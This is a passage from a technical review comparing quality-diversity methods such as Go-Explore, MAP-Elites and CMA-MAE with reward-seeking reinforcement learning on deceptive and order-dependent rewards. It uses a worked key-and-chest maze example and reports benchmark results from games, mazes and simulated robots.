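| Game frames needed to solve level 1 | 640 million (successful runs only) | 58 million |
| Average score of the final policies | 43,763 | 666,474 |

The final scores differ by a factor of fifteen, but most of that gap arose after the search. Ecoffet and colleagues trained the better networks on sequences that stopped at the end of level 3. The levels after that are nearly identical, so the networks could solve about 50 on average. The number of rooms found and the number of frames needed for level 1 are fairer measures of the search, and they still show a large difference.

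Even so, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the keys, because the richer cells also replaced a blurred picture with exact coordinates and added the level number. The rule for choosing cells also favoured the highest level reached. No run removed only the keys from the cells. The level number probably matters for the same reason as the keys, since without it a room in level 4 would look like a room the agent had already visited in level 3. It also lets the archive grow without limit, and Ecoffet and colleagues expected the search to keep finding new cells for as long as it ran.

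*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of the algorithm that also gives a bonus to the cell with the most keys at each location. The weight of a cell starts at 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times exploration has visited it, and the bonus adds 1. Take two cells at the same spot, each visited 99 times and with both neighbouring cells already in the archive. The weight is 0.1 without the bonus and 1.1 with it, so the algorithm picks the cell with the bonus eleven times as often. With these cells, the final policies averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of 1.2 million. With picture cells whose resolution the program tuned as it ran, they averaged 43,791. This comparison has the same confounds as before, and the bonus is another.

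### A full archive in Pitfall

The closest to a direct test is Pitfall, where the cells Ecoffet and colleagues used in 2019 recorded only the room and the agent's position. The search found all 255 rooms, and after about two billion frames it had found nearly all the cells it would ever find. The score kept rising for another billion frames because many routes with different scores lead to the same cell, and better routes kept replacing worse ones. It then levelled off at an average of 70,264 points, 63 per cent of the maximum of 112,000. Ecoffet and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, in which the search can't find a higher-scoring route starting from any route in the archive.

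A search covered its whole descriptor space but got stuck well short of the best return, probably because the cells don't record which treasures the agent has already taken. Two agents at the same position may have taken different treasures and so have different ones left to find. The cell keeps only the agent with the higher score, even if the other is better placed to earn more. Recording the treasures taken would create up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations for every position.

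Two things weaken the parallel with the key and the chest. First, a treasure in Pitfall is worth the same whenever the agent picks it up, so the reward depends on which treasures the agent collects and not directly on their order. Second, the 2020 experiments got a better result with cells that again held only room and position. The final policies averaged 102,571 points, or 92 per cent of the maximum. However, that average comes after the training phase, and in 2019 the trained Pitfall policies had already scored far above the sequences they learned from, so it isn't a measure of how good the archive was.

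Go-Explore can also cross gaps in a way that MAP-Elites cannot, because it repeats actions so often that the agent keeps the same direction for about 20 actions at a time while exploring. In the plus-shaped maze, the agent could get from the key to the chest in one such run, without any stored steps in between. This may be why cells with missing task state did as well as they did.

In 2019, a search that used shrunken pictures of the screen as cells reached 22 rooms of Pitfall but earned no reward. Ecoffet and colleagues think this happened because many game states that differ in important ways look almost identical on screen, so they fall into the same cell.

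Missing information about the task state also caused trouble for the final policy, as it does for the agent that sees only its position. Training failed on full-length Pitfall sequences, and Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that the network needed different actions in rooms it could barely tell apart. It saw only the screen, not the room number that had guided the search. The network had a form of memory, but training started it mid-game without the history of earlier rooms, which made it hard to learn what to remember. Training succeeded only on shorter sequences. A good descriptor therefore helps with the search in an order-dependent task, but the policy must also be able to keep track of the task state in some form.

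A robot experiment in the 2020 paper comes closer to the ordered events of the maze. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and received a reward only when the object was in place. For those two shelves, the arm had to release the latch, open the door and deliver the object, in that order. The cells captured nearly the full state of the task, recording the gripper's position, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and how far the door and the latch had moved. The search reliably found successful sequences for all four shelves within 20 million frames, and the training phase turned them into reliable policies in 198 of 200 runs.

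For comparison, Ecoffet and colleagues ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for entering rarely visited cells, using the same cells. It found no reward in two billion frames. Including task state in the cells was therefore not enough without an archive that keeps each intermediate state and lets the search restart from it. They didn't run the archive without the latch and door readings, so the experiment doesn't show how much those readings contributed.

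### Key cells in Zelda

One experiment added a key to the cells of an ordinary MAP-Elites search. Windsor, O'Shea and Wu (2023), in *Exploring Novel Quality Diversity Methods For Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, evolved networks of about 7,000 weights to play a simple version of Zelda, in which the player must find a key before opening the door. The descriptor recorded which of ten levels a network won, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, so a network that found the key on every level but never reached a door shared a cell with one that did nothing.

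Windsor and colleagues then recorded separately, for each level, whether the network got the key. This raised the number of cells to 2²⁰, or about a million, although only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them are reachable, since no network can win a level without its key. They report that the search solved a level after about 80,000 evaluations instead of 400,000. The archive ended with 38 elites in one run and 56 in another, compared with 5 in a similar 300,000-evaluation run without key cells. Six of the elites had found the key on a level other than the one they solved, so the new cells stored the kind of stepping stone that the old descriptor ignored.

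The rest of the evidence is weak. The searches with key cells also had a looser limit on steps per level, and other results suggest that this limit matters a great deal. A different variant of MAP-Elites, without key cells but with 50,000 steps per level, produced a network that solved seven levels after only 13,000 evaluations. No search with key cells solved more than one level, whereas a plain run had solved two within 50,000 evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with the claimed speed-up. The searches with key cells found more elites partly because their archive had many more cells to fill.

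### Recording the journey

Both Go-Explore and the Zelda experiment relied on somebody knowing that keys matter. Without that knowledge, the search can record more of the agent's trajectory, which may include whatever the reward depends on.

In the plus-shaped maze, the descriptor might be the agent's square after move 5 together with its final square. All 21 × 21 = 441 combinations are reachable. A policy that stands on W5 after move 5 already has the key, so no policy in those cells can be worth 1. The key-fetcher is therefore not replaced there, and the search can extend its route back to the chest through cells with different final squares. But this depends on timing. A policy that waits two moves before setting off is only on W3 after move 5, so it shares cells with policies that turn round at W3 and open the chest without the key, and these replace it.

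A descriptor tied to an event avoids this. For example, it could record the final square and which object the agent touched first (the key, the chest or neither), which gives 21 + 21 + 19 = 61 reachable cells. A policy that touches the key first can never have a return of 1, whenever it arrives, and a full archive must contain a policy that touched the key first and finished on the chest, which has a return of 10.

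The 16 descriptors in Garrabé and colleagues' robot-arm experiments also tie measurements to moments or events, but each descriptor had its own grid. In the plus-shaped maze, a separate grid for the first object touched would keep one policy that fetches the key, but it would reject another that fetches the key and ends a few squares nearer the chest, because both have a reward of 0. The archive can store the steps between the key and the chest only if one descriptor combines the final square with the first object touched.

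The experiments provide little evidence about rewards that depend on the order of events. Each candidate was a starting pose and one straight movement made after the gripper had closed, so there were few events to order. Success in all four tasks was also judged by the result, such as whether the drawer was open by at least 10 centimetres.

The direction patterns that Pugh and colleagues tested in 2016 record the order of an agent's movements, but not the order of the events that earn reward. They would separate some histories in the plus-shaped maze, since "west, east, east" differs from "east, west, west". However, an agent that turns back one square short of the key produces the same pattern as one that takes it. When the agent without the key then opens the chest for a reward of 1, it replaces an agent that took the key but stopped before reaching the chest.

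In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also used descriptors of whole trajectories, in this case to train language models on household tasks in a text-based simulation and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They note that two Sokoban solutions can push the boxes in different orders and end in the same state. One of their Sokoban descriptors is based on transitions between directions of movement. The method samples a group of attempts at each task and gives extra credit to attempts whose descriptors differ from the rest of the group.

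On the household tasks, a descriptor of the places the agent visited raised the measured variety from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6 to 90.5 per cent. A descriptor of the types of action it took also raised variety, but success fell further, to 86.8 per cent. Training can therefore use such descriptors with a modest drop in success. The experiment doesn't test whether they protect stepping stones, because the method trains a single model and keeps no archive, and Fu and colleagues measured variety only among successful attempts.

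The search can also learn its descriptor from a full record of the episode. In the air-hockey task in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), many different paths of the puck end in the same small patch of the table, and a hand-written grid of final positions counts them all as one behaviour. The descriptors that AURORA learned from the sensor record drew on several features of the data. The paper concludes that they may capture variety more generally than a hand-written descriptor, provided the record contains strictly more information. In the plus-shaped maze, the record would need to include the key, or at least every position along the way, and the learned descriptor would still have to keep that information when it compressed the record to a few numbers.

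A search can also compare records directly. Mouret and Doncieux (2012), in *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, compared several ways of rewarding varied behaviour on three robot tasks. A generic measure based on the Hamming distance, which counts the places where two records differ, was at least as efficient as measures designed for each task. When the records describe an episode step by step, this distance separates two robots that did the same things in a different order. But it gives every difference equal weight, so two robots that follow the same route can look very different if one starts a move later.

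Qu and colleagues designed a method specifically for history-dependent rewards. It trains several learners in parallel, each with its own policy. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, reads each learner's history of states and actions and compresses it into a list of numbers that represents the policy. Training optimises for both reward and distance between these lists. The researchers report that the method outperforms several recent alternatives under both history-dependent and ordinary rewards. It keeps no archive, so its results are not evidence about coverage.

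Because such rewards are rare, Qu and colleagues train the transformer mostly on histories with high returns. They weight a history with return r by σ(r)^(1/T), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at r = 0, and a smaller T favours high returns more strongly. In the plus-shaped maze, with T = 0.1, a chest-first history would get about 45 times the weight of a key-fetcher's history. The key-fetcher's history would stay in the data, but the transformer would rarely train on it.

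## Quality-diversity against reward-seeking search

Somebody who needs one good policy has no use for the rest of an archive, so the fair test is to give every search the same number of evaluations and compare the best policy each one finds. Most of the experiments that come close to this test date from 2022 and 2023 and use the reinforcement learning methods of that time. Two studies from 2026 are more up to date.

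### A hundred generated mazes

Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, ran the most direct comparison. A program generated 100 mazes on a grid of six by six squares, always with some way through. The agent starts in one corner and wins by entering the square in the opposite corner. It observes only its own position and can move up to half a square in each direction per step. Winning is worth 1. An agent that has not won after 72 steps receives

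1 − (distance from its last position to the goal) / (distance from the start to the goal)

An agent that stops one square short of the goal scores about 0.86, even if a wall stands in between. The policy is a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units. Each method ran six times on each maze, and each run lasted 2,000 rounds of 100 episodes, or 14.4 million steps.

Two of the methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and an evolution strategy (ES), optimise for reward alone. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. ES tests many noisy copies of a network and moves the network's weights towards the copies that scored well. Feiden and Garcke also ran one evolution strategy that optimised for novelty alone and another that optimised for both novelty and reward.

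They compare these with MAP-Elites and Voronoi-Elites, which has no grid. Voronoi-Elites keeps 72 policies. Each time a new one arrives, it deletes the lower-return policy from the pair whose behaviours are closest. Every 20 rounds it repeats the deletion until only 20 policies are left, and the collection then grows back.

| Search | Descriptor | Mazes where it returned a solution (of 100) | Mazes where it ever saw one | Average reward |
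|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | none | 16.3 | 18.3 | 0.58 |
| Evolution strategy, reward | none | 17.7 | 60 | 0.524 |
| Evolution strategy, novelty | final position | 19.7 | 64.2 | 0.243 |
| Evolution strategy, both | final position | 21.9 | 63.5 | 0.481 |
| MAP-Elites | final position | 86.8 | 86.8 | 0.969 |
| MAP-Elites | average state and action | 87.8 | 87.8 | 0.974 |
| MAP-Elites | direction of travel | 86.8 | 86.8 | 0.967 |
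| Voronoi-Elites | final position | 94.2 | 94.2 | 0.991 |
| Voronoi-Elites | average state and action | 91.5 | 91.5 | 0.983 |
| Voronoi-Elites | direction of travel | 89.5 | 89.5 | 0.973 |
| Voronoi-Elites | full trajectory | 90 | 90 | 0.981 |

MAP-Elites returned a solution about five times as often as the reward-seeking methods, but part of that lead comes from whether a method keeps the solutions it finds. When a noisy copy of the network reaches the goal, an evolution strategy uses it only to help update the weights and then discards it, and the updated network may not reach the goal. MAP-Elites stores a policy with a reward of 1 in its cell and never replaces it with a worse one, because no policy can score higher.

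The reward-driven evolution strategy found a solution in 60 mazes but returned one in only 17.7. If it had saved the best policy it tested, it would have solved all 60, and the gap to MAP-Elites would have shrunk from 69 mazes to 27, with the remaining 27 due to the search itself. Soft actor-critic kept nearly every solution it found, but it found one in only 18.3 mazes.

The experiment does not compare MAP-Elites with a plain genetic algorithm that selects by return, keeps its best policy and uses the same mutation. That would have been the cleanest comparison, since the archive would have been the only difference.

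Neither of the usual summary numbers predicted which method would solve the most mazes. Among the MAP-Elites versions, the direction descriptor gave the highest QD-score and final position the lowest, yet both versions solved 86.8 mazes. The three Voronoi-Elites versions with QD-scores between those two all solved more. Feiden and Garcke divided each score by the number of policies the archive can hold. An archive of final positions has to include policies that finish all over the floor, including far from the goal, so by a rough calculation its average return can't rise much above 0.45 even when it is full and contains a solution. An archive of direction patterns has no such limit, since agents with many different patterns can all finish close to the goal.

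Average reward was misleading in a similar way. The evolution strategy that followed novelty alone had the lowest average, 0.243, but found more solutions than soft actor-critic, which averaged 0.58. Under this reward, an agent stuck in a dead end near the goal scores almost as high as one that reaches it.

The best method also had the smallest archive. Feiden and Garcke could not say why the extinctions helped. One possible reason, based on the corridor estimate, is that the search picks the policy at the frontier far more often from 72 stored policies than from 2,304. But Feiden and Garcke changed the container and added extinctions in the same step, so their results can't separate the two effects.

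### Searches that beat MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites was outperformed in other experiments from the same period. *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues, 2022) tested it in three mazes and three robot control tasks with sparse rather than deceptive rewards. In the mazes, a robot that reaches the goal after t of its T steps earns 1 − t/T, and any other robot earns 0, so the return can't guide the search until some policy reaches the goal.

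Their own method, Curiosity-ES, is an evolution strategy with a second source of reward. A neural network learns to predict the robot's next state from its current state and action, and its prediction error is high when the robot does something the network has not been trained on. The method adds up these errors over the episode to get a curiosity score, puts return and curiosity on the same scale, and ranks policies by 80 per cent return and 20 per cent curiosity. It then trains the network on what the population did, so familiar behaviour no longer gets a high curiosity score.

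Curiosity-ES found the reward in all six tasks. MAP-Elites found it in all three control tasks but never found a rewarded policy in the HARD maze. In a maze with several routes to the goal, MAP-Elites did better than an evolution strategy driven by novelty. Le Tolguenec and colleagues conclude that spreading the search evenly works when many paths lead to the goal, while a narrow route needs mutations with some direction.

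The descriptor may be partly responsible. It combined the robot's final position and final velocity into four numbers, each with 50 divisions, which makes 6.25 million cells. Two robots that end at the same spot with different speeds fill two cells. In the corridor estimate, every such extra cell lengthens the wait for a useful parent.

The result gives little support to reward-seeking search. Every method compared encouraged new behaviour to some degree, and the reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3 with the same curiosity bonus, found the reward in only one of the three mazes.

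Lexicase selection is a more serious rival because it uses only reward. It splits the return into many parts and never adds them up. To choose each parent, it puts the parts in a new random order, keeps only the policies that score best on the first part, then keeps the best of those on the next, and continues until one policy remains.

Suppose a maze has four regions, and a robot is scored on its progress towards the goal in each. Robot P, in the dead end, scores 100, 40, 0 and 0, for a total of 140. Robot Q, on the true route, scores 100, 0, −60 and 10, for a total of 50. A search that compares totals always prefers P. Lexicase selection compares the robots on one region at a time, in random order, and picks Q whenever the fourth region comes before the second and third, which happens in a third of all shuffles. Q can therefore survive as a stepping stone without an archive.

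*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, using the same number of evaluations, the same mutations and ten runs for each. In a deceptive maze, lexicase selection never escaped the trap when the reward was summed into a single total. When the reward was split by region of the maze, it reached the goal sooner than MAP-Elites, which also got there. Splitting the reward by stretches of time instead worked about as well in this maze, so the method did not require the robot's position.

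The other task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares without repeating any. The score was the number of squares visited before the first mistake. MAP-Elites used the knight's last square as its descriptor, and lexicase selection counted visited squares separately in each part of the board. With the board divided into 16 or 64 parts, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites, even though every method had filled all 64 cells at every stage of the run. As in the key-and-chest maze, the score depended on the whole path but the cell depended only on where the path ended, so MAP-Elites could fill every cell and still find shorter tours than another method.

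Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity*, draw a general objection from this kind of case. An ordinary reward-seeking search receives one number per policy, while MAP-Elites also receives a descriptor. If MAP-Elites wins, the extra information may explain it, and keeping policies different may have contributed little. They propose deriving the descriptor and the separate objectives from one learned summary of behaviour, so that both kinds of search start from the same information, but they do not report running this test. The objection applies to most comparisons in this field, including the hundred mazes.

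MAP-Elites had even worse results in a 2026 experiment. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* ran each method ten times on each of six tasks, which came from three pairs of related mazes, such as one maze with two different starting points. In the table, a success is a run in which any policy reached the goal.

| Method | Successful runs (of 60) | Range over the six tasks (of 10) |
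|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 7 | 0 to 3 |
| MAP-Elites with adaptive mutations (CMA-ME) | 6 | 0 to 4 |
| Novelty search on each maze separately | 30 | 1 to 8 |
| Novelty search sharing policies between the two mazes | 44 | 4 to 9 |
| The same, with a push to search different regions | 59 | 9 to 10 |

The last method searches both mazes of a pair at once. It sometimes tries a policy from one maze in the other, and it pushes new networks away from regions of weight space that either search has recently covered. MAP-Elites used the distance to the goal as its return and novelty search did not use it, so the deceptive reward may have hurt MAP-Elites's performance despite the protection of its archive.

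The software and layouts differed from those used by Coiffard and colleagues, who in 2025 solved a maze from the same simulator with MAP-Elites within 200,000 evaluations. Because such settings affect the results so much, one experiment can't give a final ranking of the algorithms. None of the methods tested in the 2026 mazes sought reward alone, so the table ranks only ways of exploring and doesn't show how they compare with reward-seeking search.

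### Walking robots and the ant-maze pitfall

In the mazes above, steering is easy and finding the way is hard. *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization*, by Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues (2022), made both hard. Their results became the reference figures for three benchmark tasks in *Assessing Quality-Diversity Neuro-Evolution Algorithms Performance in Hard Exploration Problems*:

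- In point-maze, a point has 200 steps to leave a small maze with two walls. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the exit.
- In ant-maze, a four-legged robot has 3,000 steps to cross a large maze, with the same kind of reward. It has to learn to walk as well as to find the way.
- In ant-trap, the same robot earns reward for running forwards, but starts in front of a trap that stops it.

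The table gives the median of five runs, after a million steps in point-maze and 100 million in the other two environments. The ant-maze figures are the closest distance to the goal, so lower is better.

| Algorithm | Kind of search | Point-maze return | Ant-maze distance | Ant-trap return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | reward | −126 | 26 | 1,075 |
| TD3 | reward | −129 | 35 | 1,131 |
| RND | reward plus a bonus for unfamiliar states | −102 | 31 | 1,014 |
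| PGA-ME | MAP-Elites with reward gradients | −126 | 18 | 1,455 |
| QD-PG | MAP-Elites with reward and diversity gradients | −24 | 1 | 1,540 |

Both reward-only methods stopped at a wall in the two mazes and in the trap. In ant-maze, a distance below 25 means that the robot got past all the walls. Of the five methods, only the two archive methods did this, and only QD-PG reached the goal area.

The ant-maze column omits the return because a robot that gets through by a long detour can score worse on it than one that never gets through. The return sums the distance to the goal over all 3,000 steps, so it depends on how long the robot stays far away.

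For example, a robot that starts 60 units from the goal might walk straight to a wall 26 units from the goal in 500 steps, at an average distance of 43, and stay there for the remaining 2,500 steps. Its return is −(500 × 43 + 2,500 × 26) = −86,500. A second robot goes round the walls, at an average distance of 45, and reaches the goal after 2,400 steps. Its return is −(2,400 × 45) = −108,000, which is worse, although it solved the maze and the first robot did not. At the same average distance, the second robot would have to arrive within about 1,920 steps to get the higher return. Point-maze hardly has this problem, since the point can cross it in a few dozen steps.

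An archive of final positions solves only part of the problem. It keeps both robots, because they finish in different cells, but a user who then picks the elite with the highest return gets the one at the wall. A reward-seeking search does worse, since it may discard the slow solution even after finding it, because its return is lower. The remedy is to judge the returned policy by whether it reached the goal, or by how close it came, whatever reward the search used.

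In *Efficient Exploration using Model-Based Quality-Diversity with Gradients*, Lim, Flageat and Cully (2022) ran the same three tasks 15 times per method with smaller networks, and reported the highest return each method found. Plain MAP-Elites, with random mutations only, reached −25 in point-maze, while SAC and TD3 both reached −126. Its lead was much narrower in ant-trap, where it reached 219 against 205 for SAC and 190 for TD3. In ant-maze, on a rescaled measure of return, it reached 1.29 against 1.06 for SAC and 1.05 for TD3, but here too a higher return doesn't prove that the robot got any further.

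In these experiments, covering more of the space did not guarantee a higher return. In ant-maze, an evolution strategy that followed novelty filled 43 per cent of the cells and MAP-Elites filled 38 per cent, but MAP-Elites had the higher best return. In ant-trap, the novelty strategy filled 29 per cent and its best return was below zero, because reaching new places does not train a robot to run fast.

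### When the task changes

A policy that worked well on one task can become a local optimum when the task changes. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, using sequences of 20 tasks, or two tasks that alternated ten times. Each change might reverse the agent's actions, alter the physics or load a new puzzle, and the agent got no warning. They compared an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and several of its variants, using the same amount of computation and ten runs each.

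The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in ten of the 18 settings. The evolution strategy best balanced learning new tasks with keeping old ones in eight settings, and no reinforcement learning method did so in any. But both evolutionary methods selected by return alone, so they count here as reward-seeking search. Their advantage comes from testing changes to the weights directly, and perhaps from keeping a population, so it is not evidence for or against diversity as a goal.

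In a further test, Nisioti and colleagues isolated the effect of diversity by replacing the genetic algorithm's selection rule with Dominated Novelty Search, using descriptors the program learned itself. They tested it on DeepSea, an exploration task with a single rewarded path, where the actions needed to follow that path change repeatedly. The version with novelty found the path again after 57 per cent of these changes, compared with 11 per cent for the plain genetic algorithm.

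Only the best individual in the population showed the gain. Nisioti and colleagues normally evaluate a population by a single network whose weights are the average of all its members' weights. That network did not improve here, because averaging members that solve different tasks produces a network that solves none of them. A diverse search therefore has to return a particular member rather than the average. Similarly, the evolution strategy in the hundred mazes would have done better if it had saved the successful policies it found.

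On the running robot HalfCheetah, the reinforcement learning methods reached higher returns than either evolutionary method, with or without task changes. The reward there grows with speed, and there is no trap like the one in ant-trap.

### What decides the outcome

Whether quality-diversity search does better than reward-seeking search depends most on how strongly the reward misleads. In the original key-and-chest maze, the chest gives a reward of 10 with the key and 1 without it, and picking up the key gives no reward. Which search does better can change if the chest instead stays shut without the key and picking up the key gives a reward of 1.

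A very simple network can have just two settings, the arm to walk down without the key and the arm to walk down with it. Both start on "wait", and each mutation has a 1 in 100 chance of switching a given setting to a given arm. The solution is to go west without the key, then east with it. MAP-Elites uses the final square as its descriptor, so these networks can fill at most five cells, the centre and the ends of the four arms. The table gives the average number of evaluations that a hill climber and MAP-Elites each need to find the solution.

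| Chest without the key | Picking up the key | Hill climber | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays 1 | pays nothing | about 10,100 | at most 600 |
| stays shut | pays nothing | about 10,000 | at most 600 |
| pays 1 | pays 1 | about 5,100 | at most 600 |
| stays shut | pays 1 | about 200 | at most 600 |

In the first row, the hill climber finds the eastern arm after about 100 evaluations and keeps it. It must then change both settings in a single mutation, because a network that only fetches the key would score 0. The chance of such a mutation is 1 in 10,000. When the chest is shut and the key gives no reward, there is no trap, but the first half of the route also earns nothing, so both changes must again happen in one mutation. If the chest and the key each give a reward of 1, the hill climber takes whichever it finds first and is trapped half the time.

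The last row is the only one where each correct change raises the return and each wrong change leaves it the same. There the hill climber needs 100 evaluations for each setting and finishes first, because it uses no evaluations on the northern and southern arms. MAP-Elites needs about 100 to reach the key and then at most 500 more, since it has to pick the right parent out of five cells. It does equally well in every row because this network can't open the chest first and then walk to the key. When policies are lists of moves, as they were earlier, a policy that opens the chest first can replace the key-fetching policy in its cell.

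Reward-seeking search is therefore enough when every necessary stage earns reward and no wrong order of stages earns as much. Writing such a reward requires knowing the stages, as with the waypoints that Woolley and Stanley placed along the route in 2013. On HalfCheetah, however, a reward for speed meets both conditions without special knowledge.

When the reward misleads, the archive's usefulness depends on its descriptor. In 2016, methods that used only direction of travel made less progress on hard mazes than fitness search did. In a 2023 test on a hundred mazes, MAP-Elites did as well with direction as with final position, and far better than reward-seeking search. The most likely reason for the difference is maze size. The 2023 mazes have 36 squares each, and every method also succeeded on the small 2016 maze, so a poor descriptor seems to do little harm until the route is long. A learned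 descriptor can make up for a poor hand-written one, as AURORA-XCon did on the running tasks in 2025.

Quality-diversity search can lose its advantage when the evaluation budget is small. An archive uses most of its evaluations on places that lead nowhere, and a short run may end before this exploration helps. In the 2022 benchmarks, PGA-ME ended point-maze at −126, no better than SAC, whereas Lim and colleagues recorded −24 for the same method on the same task. The benchmark run's million steps are only 5,000 episodes, or about ten of the 512-policy batches that Lim and colleagues tested at a time. This is probably the main reason for the gap.

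The number of steps a search needs also depends on how it uses each episode. In ant-maze, QD-PG reached the goal after 84 million steps, while two evolution strategies with a drive for diversity needed more than 20 billion. QD-PG uses policy gradients, which learn from the reward at every step, whereas an evolution strategy compares whole episodes. *BEACON* similarly criticises novelty search and MAP-Elites for needing too many evaluations when each one is an expensive simulation or a laboratory experiment.

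Policy size no longer looks like a firm limit on search by random mutation. Pierrot and colleagues argued in 2022 that random mutations scale poorly to large networks because almost every random change is useless. They argued that policy gradients avoid this problem by computing which way to change the weights. Their networks for the walking robots had two hidden layers of 256 units. Plain MAP-Elites did well on the same tasks with layers of 64 units, though the lead in ant-trap was small.

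The 2026 results weaken that argument. On Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles that the agent sees as images, Nisioti and colleagues used random changes to evolve networks with more than a million weights. Both evolutionary methods learned the levels better than reinforcement learning on the same budget. Reinforcement learning did better on HalfCheetah, which they attribute to good solutions there being so finely tuned that small random changes spoil them. How precisely the weights must be set may therefore matter more than how many there are.

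## Bringing reward back into a diversity search

MAP-Elites uses return only to choose which of two policies keeps a cell. This lets the search spread, but most mutations are blind and most evaluations go to cells that will never hold the best policy. Strongly favouring high-return parents halved the ant's coverage in the 2026 tests, so it is not a good remedy. Researchers have therefore used reward elsewhere in the loop, in the rule for accepting a policy, in the mutation, and in the choice of which behaviours to pursue. Some recent methods drop the archive.

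All these methods depend on a descriptor, so the plus-shaped maze with the key and the chest is a useful test for each. If the descriptor is the final square, the search must keep a policy that fetches the key and earns 0, while policies that open the chest without the key earn 1.

### Thresholds that rise slowly

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is one of the strongest optimisers for problems without usable gradients. Like other evolution strategies, it moves towards the policies with the highest returns. It also stretches the bell-shaped distribution from which it samples new policies in directions that have been improving returns. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) introduced CMA-ME, which runs several CMA-ES searches, called emitters, on one shared MAP-Elites archive.

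Their main type of emitter ranks policies by what they add to the archive. Policies that filled an empty cell come first, ordered by return, followed by policies that beat an elite, ordered by how much they beat it by. If no policy in the batch changed the archive, the emitter restarts from a random elite.

Stretching the cloud of samples helps when random changes keep producing the same behaviour. If a descriptor is the average of 100 numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, nearly every average lands between 0.4 and 0.6, and the outer cells stay empty. On a test problem with this kind of descriptor, CMA-ME covered nearly twice as much of the behaviour space as MAP-Elites. In the card game Hearthstone, CMA-ME's best networks won 15 per cent more games than those of MAP-Elites or plain CMA-ES, and its QD-score was more than double that of MAP-Elites.

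The weak point is the ranking, which may draw the emitter away from a good region before it has raised returns there by much. Suppose one policy in a batch fills an empty cell with a return of 5, and another raises an elite's return from 200 to 260. The first ranks higher, so the cloud moves towards it.

CMA-MAE (covariance matrix adaptation MAP-annealing) repairs this by giving each cell a threshold t, which starts at a minimum return. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) describes the update. When the algorithm accepts a policy with return f > t, the threshold becomes

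t ← (1 − a)t + a·f

where a, the archive learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The emitter ranks policies by their gain, f − t. With a = 0 the threshold never moves, so ranking by gain is the same as ranking by return, and the algorithm is plain CMA-ES. With a = 1 the threshold jumps to the return of the policy just accepted, and the algorithm becomes CMA-ME. Values in between let the gain from a cell fade gradually as the search returns to it.

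In the original deceptive maze, a robot scores 260 in the dead end and 150 at the first bend of the true route. Suppose thresholds start at 0, the bend's cell is still empty, and an emitter can sample both places. Sending a robot to the bend then gives a gain of 150. The table shows the gain from sending one more robot to the dead end instead.

| Robots already accepted in the dead end | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 1 |
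|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| 1 | 260 | 234 | 0 |
| 3 | 260 | 190 | 0 |
| 6 | 260 | 138 | 0 |

With a = 0 the search always favours the dead end, and with a = 1 it switches to the bend as soon as one robot has reached the dead end. With a = 0.1 it favours the dead end six times before switching. A slow-moving threshold wastes some evaluations on a trap, but it lets the search climb more thoroughly where the slope leads to progress.

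It also lets a worse robot replace a better one. After the first robot scores 260, the threshold is only 26, so a robot scoring 100 can take the cell. Implementations therefore have to store the best policy for each cell separately.

This leniency lets a key-fetcher in only briefly. Suppose the policies in the plus-shaped maze have continuous weights, which CMA-MAE needs, and thresholds start at −1 with a = 0.1. A policy that simply walks to W4 earns 0 and raises that cell's threshold to −0.9. A key-fetcher that stops on W4 also earns 0 and gets in, whereas MAP-Elites would reject it as a tie. But the next arrival can replace it just as easily, and after seven chest-first policies have entered, the threshold is above 0 and the cell no longer accepts key-fetchers. If thresholds start at 0, the cell never accepts them.

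### Gradients in place of random changes

CMA-ME learns which search directions work well only by trying them. Bendib and colleagues point out that, like MAP-Elites, it struggles when random changes to the weights rarely produce any reward.

Nilsson and Cully (2021), in *Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites*, combined MAP-Elites with reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, PGA-MAP-Elites (PGA-ME in the earlier comparisons), keeps the usual loop but changes the mutations. Half of the new policies get random changes, as before. The other half follow a critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given state. The critic learns by the method of TD3, in which the estimate for an action should equal

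reward now + γ × (estimate for the next action in the next state)

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts later reward. To improve a policy, the program takes recorded states, computes which change in each action would raise the critic's estimate, and adjusts the weights to produce those actions. None of this costs an extra episode until it tests the new policy.

The algorithm adds every tested policy's recorded steps to a replay buffer before checking whether the policy enters the archive, so it can still train on steps from rejected policies. The buffer has a limited size and drops its oldest steps first, according to *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022). A buffer of a million steps would hold about 33,000 episodes of 30 moves each, so a key-fetcher's walk to W5 would stay available for training long after the policy had failed to enter its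 cell.

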